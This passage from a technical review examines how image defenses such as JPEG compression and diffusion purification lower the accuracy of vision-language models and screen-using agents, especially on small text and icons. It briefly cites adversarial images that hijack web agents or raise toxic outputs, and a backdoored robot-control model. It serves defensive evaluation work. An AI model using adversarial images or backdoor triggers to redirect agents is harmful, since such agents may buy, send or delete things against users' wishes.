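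The researchers attribute the 6.4-point difference between the two baselines to variation in the API's responses. Random variation alone is an unlikely cause if both runs covered all 1,000 questions. Even if 20% of the answers had flipped at random, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.4 points. A smaller set of questions or a change to the model on the provider's side would explain the gap more easily. In either case, the original and compressed images need to go through the model in the same period, preferably in mixed order.

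Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that degraded images can improve a model's answers. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained an average of 1.08 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures. LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 points on the school science questions in ScienceQA that include images.

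Their explanation is that degradation removes distracting detail and helps a model focus on the relevant part of the image. As evidence, they measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer) over ScienceQA images. Attention generally became more concentrated as degradation increased, but the answers did not reliably improve. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ScienceQA rose by 0.7 points with noise but fell by 1.4 with snow and 1.3 with fog.

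The average gains are also small enough to be chance. The ScienceQA scores are consistent with a test set of 2,017 questions, so 0.35 points is about seven answers. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of a paired difference would be 1 point, about as large as LLaVA-1.5's average gain. That average covers five kinds of damage, but averaging doesn't remove chance error in the baseline, because all five comparisons use the same baseline run.

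A few individual gains are harder to dismiss. LLaVA-1.6's MathVista score rose from 26.5% to 29.8% with noise and to 30.7% with fog. But noise lowered the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 61.6% to 57.5%. On TextVQA, which requires reading, every kind of damage lowered the scores of all three models. Out-of-focus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 23.7 points.

Some of the published figures also look like errors. For Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, the results with fog match those for undamaged images in every column. After software restored the degraded images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.00% on ScienceQA questions with images in every condition. Guessing would score higher on multiple-choice questions, so a fault in the test is more likely than a real effect of restoration.

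A paired bootstrap can distinguish a real gain from one that arises by chance from the choice of questions. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* used one to test whether changing the style of a marker drawn on an image affects accuracy. The same procedure works for comparing original and degraded images, with a correction for the number of treatments and models tested. A gain that passes this test should then reappear on new questions.

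The attention explanation needs further testing. If more concentrated attention causes the gains, degrading the image should concentrate attention more for questions the model starts answering correctly than for those it starts answering incorrectly. The same questions should also improve with each new draw of noise. If different questions improve each time, the model is probably just changing answers it was uncertain about.

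### When compression changes the ranking of models

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* also compared nine models on images saved with the default JPEG setting and at qualities 70, 80 and 90. People hardly notice the differences between these versions. On a BLINK benchmark task in which models judge which of two marked points is closer to the camera, the models' ranking changed considerably with JPEG quality. On MME, a more conventional benchmark, only one pair of models swapped places.

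The rankings are unstable partly because the test is small. The published BLINK scores are multiples of 1/85, so one answer is worth 1.2 points. With the default markers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 66 correct answers, InternVL3-8B had 65 and GPT-4.1 had 64. If compression changed two answers, it could change the order of these models. The JPEG results are given only as ranks, so it isn't possible to calculate how many points each model gained or lost.

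Even so, a deployer choosing between closely matched models should compare them with the defense switched on, because the model that scores best on original images may not score best on the compressed images it will receive in use.

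## What diffusion purification costs

Compression, noise and blur remove or mask detail. Diffusion purification also replaces the lost detail with new detail, because it adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to produce a clean version. That version can look sharp and still show the wrong digit, so a person inspecting it may see no sign of damage.

### Adding noise and taking it away

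Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, give the first step as

x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · e

Here x is the image, e is random noise and t is the noise level, a number from 0 to 1. With the settings in their paper, a(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), which falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1, where almost nothing of the image remains. At t = 0.075, the formula multiplies the image by 0.97 and the noise by 0.25. If color values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 33 on the scale from 0 to 255, much larger than an attacker's change of 8 per pixel.

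In the second step, a neural network estimates the noise in the picture, removes part of it, and repeats this as the noise level falls, until t reaches 0. Researchers trained the network on photographs with known noise added. Where the content of the noisy picture is unclear, the network fills in what photographs usually contain.

If the noise level is too low, some of the attack survives. Wang and colleagues measured this on MiniGPT-4 with a perturbation of up to 16/255, which raised the share of toxic responses from 34.8% to 53.6%. Purification lowered the share only to 45.0% at t = 0.05, and to 37.6% at t = 0.1. If the noise level is too high, the network has to generate too much of the image. The content of the pictures changed at t = 0.5 and differed substantially from the originals at t = 0.75.

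A rough calculation shows how legible small print remains under the noise. The digits 3 and 8 differ mainly in two short strokes on the left, and the calculation assumes each stroke covers 2 by 3 pixels. The table gives the chance that an ideal reader confuses the two digits, knowing exactly where the strokes would be and how dark. Pale print is 60 levels darker than the paper. In the last two columns, averaging first shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, which blurs each stroke into a single pixel.

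| Noise level t | Noise (0–255 scale) | Black print, full size | Pale print, full size | Black print, shrunk | Pale print, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.075 | 33 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 92 | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 259 | 0.2% | 24% | 33% | 46% |

Shrinking a page image makes the same noise far more harmful, because the noise has fewer pixels to average out over. A noise level that is safe for a full-size page can therefore ruin a shrunken one.

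### Why letters come out wrong

A real purifier does worse than the ideal reader because it isn't given the information that the image shows a digit. Lin et al. and Wang et al. both used a 256-by-256-pixel diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and objects. Almost any similar fur can replace a patch hidden by noise, but a hidden stroke of an 8 has only one correct replacement, and training on such photographs does little to teach a network which strokes form valid characters. The purifier also can't use the user's question or the rest of a sentence to work out a missing letter.

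Digits that fill the picture can survive purification. Fu and colleagues purified attacked images from MNIST, a set of single handwritten digits, and the image-labeling model CLIP recognized 79.6% of them, compared with 75.2% of the unattacked, unpurified originals. The problem is therefore worst for characters whose strokes are only a few pixels wide.

Purification can also change an image more than the attack did. Fu and colleagues compared purified photographs with the originals after an attack that changed no color value by more than 4 levels. Their figures for the LLaVA captioning test, converted from decibels, correspond to a typical difference of about 14 levels for the purifier DiffPure and 8 for their own method. Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical result consistent with this. The purifier's changes are not aimed at misleading the model, so they may not affect its caption, but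 a random change can still erase a decimal point in the image.

Zhu and colleagues instead train the image generator Stable Diffusion on pairs of attacked and clean images, so that it learns to remove perturbations specifically. The generator works on a compressed version of the image, and the compression could also degrade small print.

### Choosing the noise level

DiffPure uses one fixed noise level for every image. This is simple, but a level high enough to remove a difficult attack degrades unattacked images unnecessarily.

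Fu and colleagues' method, DiffCAP, chooses a noise level for each image. It raises the level in steps of 0.01 and encodes the image as a vector with CLIP's vision encoder after each step. It stops adding noise and starts removing it when two successive vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, which means that the image's meaning, as CLIP measures it, has stopped changing much. The researchers set this threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

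This usually stops well below DiffPure's 0.075, which should preserve detail. But the vector describes the whole picture, and the rule doesn't check whether small print has survived. The best threshold also depends on the type of image. Calibration gave 0.95 for color photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches, and a higher threshold generally means more noise. If documents behave like sketches, calibrating on them could increase the noise for the images with the thinnest strokes.

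The third approach, *Divide and Conquer* (2025), argues that uniform noise damages harmless pixels along with the attacked ones, so it applies strong noise to the pixels that the target model focuses on and weak noise to the rest. The official noise levels for ImageNet are 0.4 and 0.2. In Lin and colleagues' version, the strong noise covers the 15% of the image with the highest activity in the model's vision encoder.

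To combine two noise levels in one picture, the purifier starts removing noise everywhere from level 0.4. Until it reaches 0.2, it keeps replacing the weakly treated area with a copy of the original noised to the current level. The network therefore restores that area from the original at 0.2, but has to rebuild the rest from what was visible at 0.4. This division is risky for reading text because a sign that stands out in a photograph may draw the model's focus, and its letters then get the strongest noise.

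### Photographs lose little, text loses much

Fu and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 clean images from each of four datasets. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, which is scored with CIDEr. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA tests reading text in images. JPEG-DL is a compression step with learned settings.

| Dataset | No defense | DiffPure | DiffCAP | JPEG-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
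| COCO | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 | 113.3 |
| Flickr30k | 77.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 20.9 | 28.3 | 34.6 |

DiffPure lowered the COCO score by 8%, the VQAv2 score by 10% and the TextVQA score by 44%. DiffCAP lowered the TextVQA score by 24% and JPEG-DL lowered it by 7%, so a deployer who mainly needs the model to read text would lose far less with compression than with either purifier. OpenFlamingo, the other model in the test, lost almost the same shares on TextVQA, 43% with DiffPure and 22% with DiffCAP.

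With 500 questions, chance is unlikely to explain these losses on text. Even if the per-question score differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, while LLaVA lost 16.2 and 8.8 points. Attacking the TextVQA images barely changed DiffPure's scores, which were 22.0 and 22.2 under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255, so the purification itself was what limited accuracy.

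DiffCAP's gain of 4.9 points on COCO is weak evidence that purification improves captions. Its Flickr30k score fell, and in a separate test by the same researchers on 100 COCO images, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's score from 125.9 to 122.2. The TextVQA loss was 11.8 points in that test, compared with 8.8 in the main comparison.

Much of DiffPure's loss on captions comes from its noise level. Fu and colleagues also tested DiffPure on COCO at a noise level of 0.02. Their published differences imply a CIDEr score of 114.4 on images attacked within 2/255, higher than the 106.5 that DiffPure reached on clean images at 0.075. Against a stronger attack of 8/255, however, DiffPure scored 6.5 points lower at 0.02 than at 0.075. Reports of DiffPure's loss should therefore include the noise level.

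### A wine list and a drawing lesson

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang et al.) compares defenses against image-based attacks. It reports that running DiffPure on clean images from MM-Vet, a benchmark that tests several abilities, reduced performance most in the text-reading category. It also shows how such losses appear in individual answers.

In one example, the user asks for the total price of a bottle of Merlot and a bottle of Cabernet. The prices are 139.99 and 109.99, and the undefended model correctly answers 249.98. After purification, the model answers 233.98. The wrong total is plausible, and the model doesn't mention that the image is hard to read. In the other example, the fourth step of an illustrated drawing lesson is "nose". After purification, the model answers only that the user should draw a picture. A user would probably notice this failure, but could easily pay the wrong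 total in the first example.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to DiffPure's distortion of images that contain text. They don't report the noise level or how they resized the images, so it is unclear from the examples how much of the distortion came from purification. If their version shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels, as the DiffPure-based defense of Wang and colleagues does, the prices may have been illegible before DiffPure added any noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking and enlarging images for the diffusion model may introduce artifacts.

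### Shrinking the image or cutting it into tiles

Lin and colleagues designed their protocol, AgenticPure, partly to separate purification from resizing. Their model is Qwen3-VL-8B, and their reading test asks one TextVQA question per image. They ran Divide-and-Conquer both on images shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels and on tiles of that size at native resolution. The tiles overlap by 32 pixels, and the software blends the overlaps to avoid visible seams.

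An image of 1024 by 768 pixels needs 20 such tiles. Resizing it to fit one tile would leave 8% as many pixels and shrink letters from 20 pixels high to less than 7. Unless the image is enlarged again, Qwen3-VL would also represent it with 64 tokens instead of 768.

Both versions remove the noise in four steps, while a third follows the official 200-step procedure on image tiles. The table gives the drop in TextVQA score on clean images, in points, with 95% intervals. SSNI is another purifier that estimates a noise level from the input.

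| Purifier | Image handling | Readout | 250 development questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | Shrunk | Vote over 8 draws | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 41.5 (38.3 to 44.6) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | Tiles | Vote over 20 draws | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 5.9 (4.0 to 7.9) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | Tiles | Mean over 4 draws | 10.8 (6.9 to 14.9) | – |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | Tiles | Mean over 4 draws | 11.4 (7.7 to 15.3) | 11.4 (7.8 to 15.1) |
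| SSNI | Tiles | Vote over 10 draws | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.8) |
| DiffCAP | Tiles | Vote over 8 draws | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | −0.1 (−2.0 to 1.7) |

The vote uses 20 draws for the tiled version and only 8 for the shrunken version, but this difference can't explain the gap. With the mean over four draws, the tiled version still loses 24.9 fewer points than the shrunken version.

To measure how much of the loss comes from shrinking alone, a tester can add a run that resizes the images without purifying them. The calculation for the digits 3 and 8 suggests that the damage from shrinking and the damage from noise compound, since noise does more harm to small letters.

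The tile layout also matters. A letter on the border between two tiles goes through the network twice, and the two reconstructions may differ. With other tile spacings, with and without blending, the TextVQA score fell by 3.1 to 7.5 points.

Lin and colleagues checked their software by repeating published tests on ordinary photographs. With their version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, accuracy on 256 clean images was 69.5%, compared with the published 74.5%. The published figure is just inside their 95% interval, so the check rules out a large error, but their version may still be slightly weaker than the original.

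### The low cost does not carry over to every model

On the older model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shrunken version lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points. Lin and colleagues report that this is 32.3 points more than the tiled version, so the tiled version must have lowered it by about 26.5. They rightly conclude that shrinking does great harm on both models. But a deployer who assumed that the 4.0-point loss measured on Qwen3-VL would hold for other models would badly underestimate the loss on Qwen2.5-VL.

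The most likely cause is that Divide-and-Conquer uses much more noise. Tiling alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because SSNI and DiffCAP also ran on tiles with Qwen2.5-VL and lowered scores by only 2.1 and 0.1 points. On attacked web pages, SSNI's noise level averaged 0.048, far below Divide-and-Conquer's 0.2 and 0.4. Using less noise also has a drawback, since DiffCAP protected the shopping agent in the same study far less than Divide-and-Conquer did.

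DiffCAP's results also differ between studies. It lowered LLaVA's TextVQA score by 8.8 points in the test by Fu and colleagues, but caused no measurable loss with Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL test used a newer model, tiles at native resolution and a vote over eight draws. Any of these could account for the difference, and the two studies aren't enough to determine which one does.

### Draws and readouts

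Purification is random, so each run, or draw, on the same image gives a slightly different picture. If a photograph shows a bus numbered 48, the model may read 48 in most draws and 43 in others. The readout turns these answers into one result.

With a vote, the system purifies the image several times, has the model answer each time and keeps the most common answer. A tester can instead score every answer and average the scores. This mean measures accuracy, but a deployed system can't use it to choose an answer because scoring requires knowing the correct one. The mean has the same expected value whether the system purifies the image 1, 4 or 100 times, so it estimates the accuracy users get if the system purifies each image once.

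A deployer who runs the tiled purifier once per image should expect to lose about 10.8 points. Reducing the loss to 4.0 points takes 20 purifications and 20 answers from the vision-language model for each question.

Voting works when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose the model reads 48 correctly in 70% of draws and misreads it as 43 in the rest. A vote over 20 draws, with ties broken at random, is right about 97% of the time. If the purifier damages the digit enough that the model reads 48 in only 40% of draws and 43 in the rest, the vote is right about 19% of the time, compared with 40% for a single draw. Voting corrects random errors but makes systematic ones more likely, so it can't recover a letter that shrinking has made illegible in every draw.

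A simple count of free-text answers splits the correct votes if some draws produce "1,482.50" and others "$1482.50". The system should convert answers to a standard form before counting them, using the same rules as the scoring. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem in the web shop, where the agent picks one of five numbered products, by averaging the model's raw scores for each number over four draws and choosing the number with the highest average.

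Scoring two purifiers differently can also make one look better than the other. The 200-step version lowered the score by 11.4 points using a mean over four draws, and the four-step version lowered it by 4.0 points using a vote over twenty. When both used the mean, the difference was 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.6, so these results don't show that more steps do more harm.

Lin and colleagues take the majority vote from *DiffBreak* (2025), in which Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that diffusion purification's reputation for robustness is partly due to improper evaluation. The same concern applies to clean images, so a report of performance loss on them should name the readout and the number of draws, and the protection figure beside it should use the same ones.

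### Counting the time

On Nvidia H100 processors, one draw for a TextVQA image took 1.41 seconds with the four-step version and 63.70 seconds with the 200-step version. The total time per image is the time for one draw multiplied by the number of draws.

| Version | 1 draw | 4 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 200 steps | 64 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 21 minutes |

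Divide-and-Conquer officially combines 20 runs, so the full procedure on tiles would take about 21 minutes per image. Lin and colleagues used only four draws for the 200-step version. The four-step version makes purification at native resolution much more practical and, as far as their data can show, lowers performance on clean images no more than the 200-step version does.

The draws are independent, so a company can run them on several processors at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. At 100,000 images a day, one draw per image would need fewer than two processors, while a vote over 20 draws would need about 33. The vote also requires the vision-language model to answer each question 20 times, which takes additional computation.

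Larger images take longer because they need more tiles. The 3,000-pixel-wide A4 scan from the downscaling example needs 266. If 20 tiles take 1.41 seconds and the time grows in proportion, one draw would take about 19 seconds and a 20-draw vote more than 6 minutes. Shrinking the image avoids this by discarding pixels, including those needed to read small print. On the web shop's smaller pages, a draw took 0.29 seconds with shrinking and 1.05 seconds with tiles.

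Other purifiers are faster per image, but their published times come from different hardware and image sizes. Fu and colleagues report about 1.1 seconds for DiffCAP and 2.3 for DiffPure, compared with 0.01 for JPEG-DL. Zhang and colleagues found that a complete answer took 7.22 seconds with DiffPure and 3.28 without a defense. The extra 4 seconds may be tolerable for someone waiting for a caption, but an agent that purifies a new screenshot before each of 30 clicks would spend an extra 2 minutes on the task, even with a single draw per screenshot.

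## Measuring the cost for agents that act on screens

An agent that misreads a screenshot may click on the wrong thing and buy, send or delete something before the user notices. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* describes a web agent's work as a cycle. The agent gets a screenshot, often with a list of clickable elements. The model proposes an action, and software extracts a command, such as "click element 21", from its answer. The browser carries out the command, the page changes, and the cycle starts again.

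Testers can measure what a defense does to this cycle at three levels.

| Level | What the test needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a target | A screenshot, an instruction and a bounding box (a rectangle around the target) | The click falls inside the box |
| Choosing one action | A screenshot, a goal and a known correct choice | The agent makes that choice |
| Finishing a task | Working software that the tester can reset, and a check of its end state | The software ends in the required state |

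Tests of single clicks and choices can use stored screenshots, but tests of whole tasks need live applications and so tend to be smaller. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering six platforms, has 3,574 questions about locating screen elements but only 967 whole tasks.

### Locating a target

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) measured how two treatments affect clicks on clean screenshots from ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 questions about locating elements on desktop, web and mobile screens. The blur had a standard deviation of 1 pixel. They tested two models, OS-Atlas and UGround. OS-Atlas answers with a box, and the software clicks the box's center. UGround answers with a single point.

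| Treatment | OS-Atlas accuracy | Clean cost | UGround accuracy | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.20% | – | 88.29% | – |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 79.25% | 4.95 | 87.50% | 0.79 |
| Gaussian blur | 80.82% | 3.38 | 87.66% | 0.63 |

JPEG compression can reduce accuracy much more for one model than for another. OS-Atlas lost a net 63 targets, while UGround lost only 10. If 5% of UGround's answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so chance could explain both of its losses. The losses for OS-Atlas are clearer, since both would exceed three standard errors even if 15% of its answers changed.

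Newer models are more accurate than either of these. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that Alibaba's agent scores 97.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, where a ceiling effect could hide mild damage from a defense. The same agent scores 81.5% on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro when it can zoom in. A test with zooming should apply the defense before or after the zoom, whichever the deployed system does.

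Target size matters for agents that act on screens as much as letter height matters for reading. Ran and Zhao sampled 896 elements from these screenshots for their attacks. The median element covered 0.8% of the screen and the smallest covered 0.018%, which is a square about 19 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 display. Reporting accuracy by target size shows whether a small average loss comes almost entirely from small icons.

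The distance of each miss is also worth recording. Both models write coordinates as digits on a scale from 0 to 1000, so an error of one in the hundreds digit moves a click by a tenth of the screen, while the same error in the last digit moves it by a thousandth. A near miss usually means the model found the right element but placed the click imprecisely, while a distant one can come from choosing another element or from one wrong digit. Attempts that fail because the software can't extract coordinates from the answer belong in a separate count, since nothing gets clicked.

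Defenses that use several random draws need a special way to combine the resulting clicks. Suppose two draws put the click near (300, 200) and a third puts it at (900, 200). The average is (500, 200), which may hit nothing. A vote over exact coordinates also fails, because even two clicks on the same button rarely match. The software can instead identify the element each click would hit and take a vote over the elements.

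### Clicks on a resized screenshot

Shrinking a screenshot changes the coordinates of everything in it. Suppose a defense reduces a screenshot from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 960 by 540. A button centered at (1500, 800) on the screen is at (750, 400) in the image the model receives. If the model correctly answers (750, 400) and the software clicks there without doubling both numbers, the click lands hundreds of pixels from the button.

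The correction reverses each change to the image. If the software crops c pixels from the left, scales the image by a factor s and then adds p pixels of padding on the left, the horizontal position on the screen is

x(screen) = (x(model) − p) / s + c

The vertical position uses the same formula with its own values, and its scale factor can differ from the horizontal one. For example, squeezing a page of 960 by 540 pixels into a square of 256 by 256 scales the width by 0.27 and the height by 0.47.

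A scale from 0 to 1000 avoids the simplest form of this error, because the middle of the screen is (500, 500) at any size, but padding can still shift clicks. Suppose a service pads a screenshot from 1,080 to 1,092 pixels high, the model's scale covers the padded image, and the software converts the answer as if the height were still 1,080. If the target is 1,000 pixels from the top, the click lands at about 989 pixels. That 11-pixel error misses a button 20 pixels tall but hits a larger one, so the results look as if the defense had blurred small details.

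Developers can fix this fault without changing the defense, so it does not belong in the clean cost. A tester can check for it without running a model by drawing a bright marker at a known point on a screenshot, passing the screenshot through the defense and finding the marker in the output. The tester then gives the marker's new position to the agent's software as if it were the model's answer, and the click should land on the original point. Finding the marker in the output is safer than calculating its position with the agent's own formula, because an error in that formula could cancel out when the software converts the position back.

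The pattern of misses also helps distinguish a scaling fault from damage to the image. A scaling fault shifts every click by an amount that grows with distance from the top-left corner, while image damage should produce more scattered misses. JPEG and blur leave the image's dimensions unchanged, so a failure to map clicks back after resizing can't explain the losses that Ran and Zhao measured.

### Choosing one action

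In Lin and colleagues' web shop, the agent makes a single choice among five product cards. Each card shows a 176-by-176-pixel photo above a product number, price and rating. The table gives the points lost on clean inputs, with 95% intervals.

| Defense | 200 development pages | 200 new pages |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, page shrunk to 256 × 256 | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) | 17.3 (11.0 to 23.8) |
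| Divide-and-Conquer, tiles | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 1.0 (−2.5 to 4.5) |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) | 0.0 (−3.0 to 3.0) |
| DiffCAP, tiles | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.5 to 2.5) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 1.0 (−2.5 to 4.5) |
| 8 levels per color channel | 3.0 (0.5 to 6.0) | 1.5 (−1.5 to 4.5) |
| Noise of 8/255 | 2.5 (0.4 to 4.9) | −1.1 (−4.0 to 1.6) |

Shrinking the page before purification increased the drop in clean performance from 3.0 to 16.5 points and left each product photo only about 47 pixels wide. The older model Qwen2.5-VL-7B also lost more with shrinking, dropping 22.5 points compared with 2.5 with tiles.

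Harsher settings reduced accuracy more. JPEG at quality 10 lowered it by 7.5 points, noise of 32/255 by 6.5, and 4 levels per color channel by 10.0. A purifier that applied a noise level of 0.4 to the whole page lowered it by 15.5. Small differences between neighboring settings mean little, since each page counts for half a point. For example, JPEG appeared to lower accuracy by 4.0 points at quality 75 but only 3.0 at quality 60, a difference of two pages.

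The web shop is a favorable case for diffusion purification. Its product photos come from ImageNet, which also trained the purifier's diffusion model, and the correct choice depends on recognizing an object. If the user asked for the cheapest product, the choice would depend on reading small printed prices. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tiled Divide-and-Conquer lowered performance by 2.5 points in the shop but by roughly 26 on questions about text in photographs. The loss for an agent that compares prices or fills in forms would probably be closer to the one for reading text.

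Lin and colleagues could score the shop easily because each page has one right answer. On most screens, though, several actions are reasonable. For example, an agent can submit a search by clicking a magnifying glass or pressing Enter. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, point out that tests based on recorded demonstrations usually accept only the recorded action, so their scores only weakly predict whether an agent finishes its tasks. If a defense leads the agent to press Enter where the recording has a click, such a test records a drop in performance even though the user is no worse off. Testers can avoid this by listing every acceptable action or by choosing screens with only one.

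### Where on the page the loss arises

In the blanking experiment by Lin and colleagues, the agent did no better than guessing when the photo of the requested product was blank. It could have picked the blank card by elimination, since the other four photos clearly showed something else, but it did not, so its choice depended on seeing the right photo.

Blanking shows which part of the page the agent needs, but a defense might do its harm elsewhere, for example by garbling the product numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore purified different parts of 400 clean pages separately, using a stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer. Purifying only the five product photos lowered accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page (interval 0.95 to 1.16). Purifying everything except the photos lowered it by 0.8 points (interval −0.3 to 1.9). Essentially all of the loss therefore came from purifying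 the photos, which cover about 30% of the page.

The result was similar for text. On 150 TextVQA images, purifying only the tiles that contained text lowered performance 1.13 times as much as purifying every tile, although this interval is wider, from 0.89 to 1.60. Purifying only the tiles without text had no measurable effect.

Leaving the background untouched would therefore save computing time but recover little of the lost accuracy. The experiment is easy to repeat with other defenses. A tester marks the decisive element on each page, then runs the agent twice, once with the defense applied only inside the marked area and once with it applied only outside. If accuracy drops in the second run, the agent probably depends on something the tester overlooked, such as a column heading or a unit of measurement.

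### From single steps to whole tasks

Small losses per step can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, the chance of finishing is p²⁰. A fall in p from 98% to 97% lowers the chance of finishing from 67% to 54%. With 100 steps, the same fall in p would lower it from 13% to 5%.

Real agents can often recover from a mistake. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its failed steps, completion of the 20-step task falls only from 92% to 89%. But a defense can also make mistakes harder to notice, for instance by blurring an error message. If the defense also lowered the repair rate from 80% to 60%, completion would fall from 92% to 79%.

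Retrying or voting over several draws can't recover an icon that downscaling has erased. Some agents also detect mistakes late. In the computer tasks of the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, more than 40% of the model's outputs contain several actions, which run in sequence before the model gets a new screenshot. The agent can also type commands instead of clicking, and these steps may depend little on how sharp the screenshot is.

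Failures also tend to cluster. In 100 tasks of 20 steps, a success rate of 97% per step means 60 failed steps. If these were spread at random, about 46 tasks would fail. If all 60 occurred in the same 10 tasks, perhaps because one application has very small icons, 90 tasks would still succeed. The accuracy per step is the same in both cases, so it cannot replace a test of whole tasks.

### What whole-task experiments have found

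Results from MMBench-GUI support a link between locating targets and finishing tasks. GPT-4o located 2.9% of the benchmark's targets and completed 9.4% of its single-application tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. When GPT-4o planned the steps and a specialized model located the targets, completion rose to 25.1% with UGround and 26.6% with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. On their own, these two models located 65.7% and 64.3% of targets, respectively. Better planning made less difference. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 23.0% of tasks alone, 3.6 points fewer than with GPT-4o as the planner.

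Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that locating targets is the main bottleneck and that task success rises roughly in line with locating accuracy. Adding UGround to GPT-4o raised completion by about a quarter of a point for each point of accuracy gained. If that rate holds, the 5 points that OS-Atlas lost to JPEG would lower completion by little more than 1 point. The estimate is fragile because it comes from comparing an agent that could barely locate anything with one that found two thirds of its targets. Current agents could also lose more because they complete more tasks. Qwen-UI-Agent, for example, completes 79.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use.

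Researchers have directly measured how preprocessing affects whole tasks for robots. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, ran a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images. The model contained a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular object in the scene, but that object was absent from the runs that measured ordinary performance.

| Treatment | Mildest setting | Task success | Harshest setting | Task success |
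|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.0% | – | 95.0% |
| JPEG | Quality 80 | 92.0% | Quality 20 | 90.8% |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.02 | 92.0% | Standard deviation 0.08 | 91.5% |

Most of the loss appears at the mildest setting, and much harsher settings add only about 1 point. If the single baseline run scored slightly high by chance, part of the initial 3-point drop is not a real loss. A robot arm can also correct its path with each new camera image, and it handles cups and boxes that remain recognizable after heavy compression. The results are encouraging for such robots but provide little evidence about an agent that must find a small checkbox.

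There is hardly any direct evidence of how these defenses affect benign tasks for agents that use screens. Ran and Zhao tested only single clicks, and Lin and colleagues tested only single choices. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* altered the product images on web pages and found that clean accuracy was only 58.5% under strong noise, but a deployed defense would normally alter the whole screenshot. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested random noise as a defense but measured only its effect on attack success. It proposes that websites add the noise to images that users upload, so human visitors would see the grainy pictures too.

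The closest match is *RealGUINoise* (2026), an interactive benchmark that disturbs web pages and other interfaces while agents use them. One disturbance blurs a page and removes its color, much as a harsh defense would. Others invert the brightness, redirect the browser or delay loading. These changes affect the interface itself, so the results would not measure how much a defense lowers performance on benign tasks. A tester could adapt the approach by altering only the screenshots the agent receives.

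### What to log

A whole-task test should run each task from the same starting state with and without the defense, and compare the results task by task. Individual steps can't be paired, because the screens can differ once the agent takes different actions in the two runs. If 20% of tasks changed between success and failure, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate on MMBench-GUI's 719 single-application tasks would be about ±3.3 percentage points.

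| What to log | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the required changes happened and whether anything else changed |
| Partial progress | Which intermediate goals the agent reached |
| Steps | Total steps, repeated clicks and runs that hit the step limit |
| Time | Separate times for the defense, the model and page loading |
| Tokens | Usage across all draws and retries |
| Harmful wrong actions | Unwanted payments, deletions, messages and changes to settings |

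An evaluation should check the state of the software to decide whether a task was completed, because an agent can report success after clicking the wrong button. A partial-progress score also helps when the tasks are very hard. On OSWorld-v2, Qwen-UI-Agent fully completes 13.9% of tasks but has a partial-progress score of 40.0%, which leaves more room to measure a drop caused by a defense.

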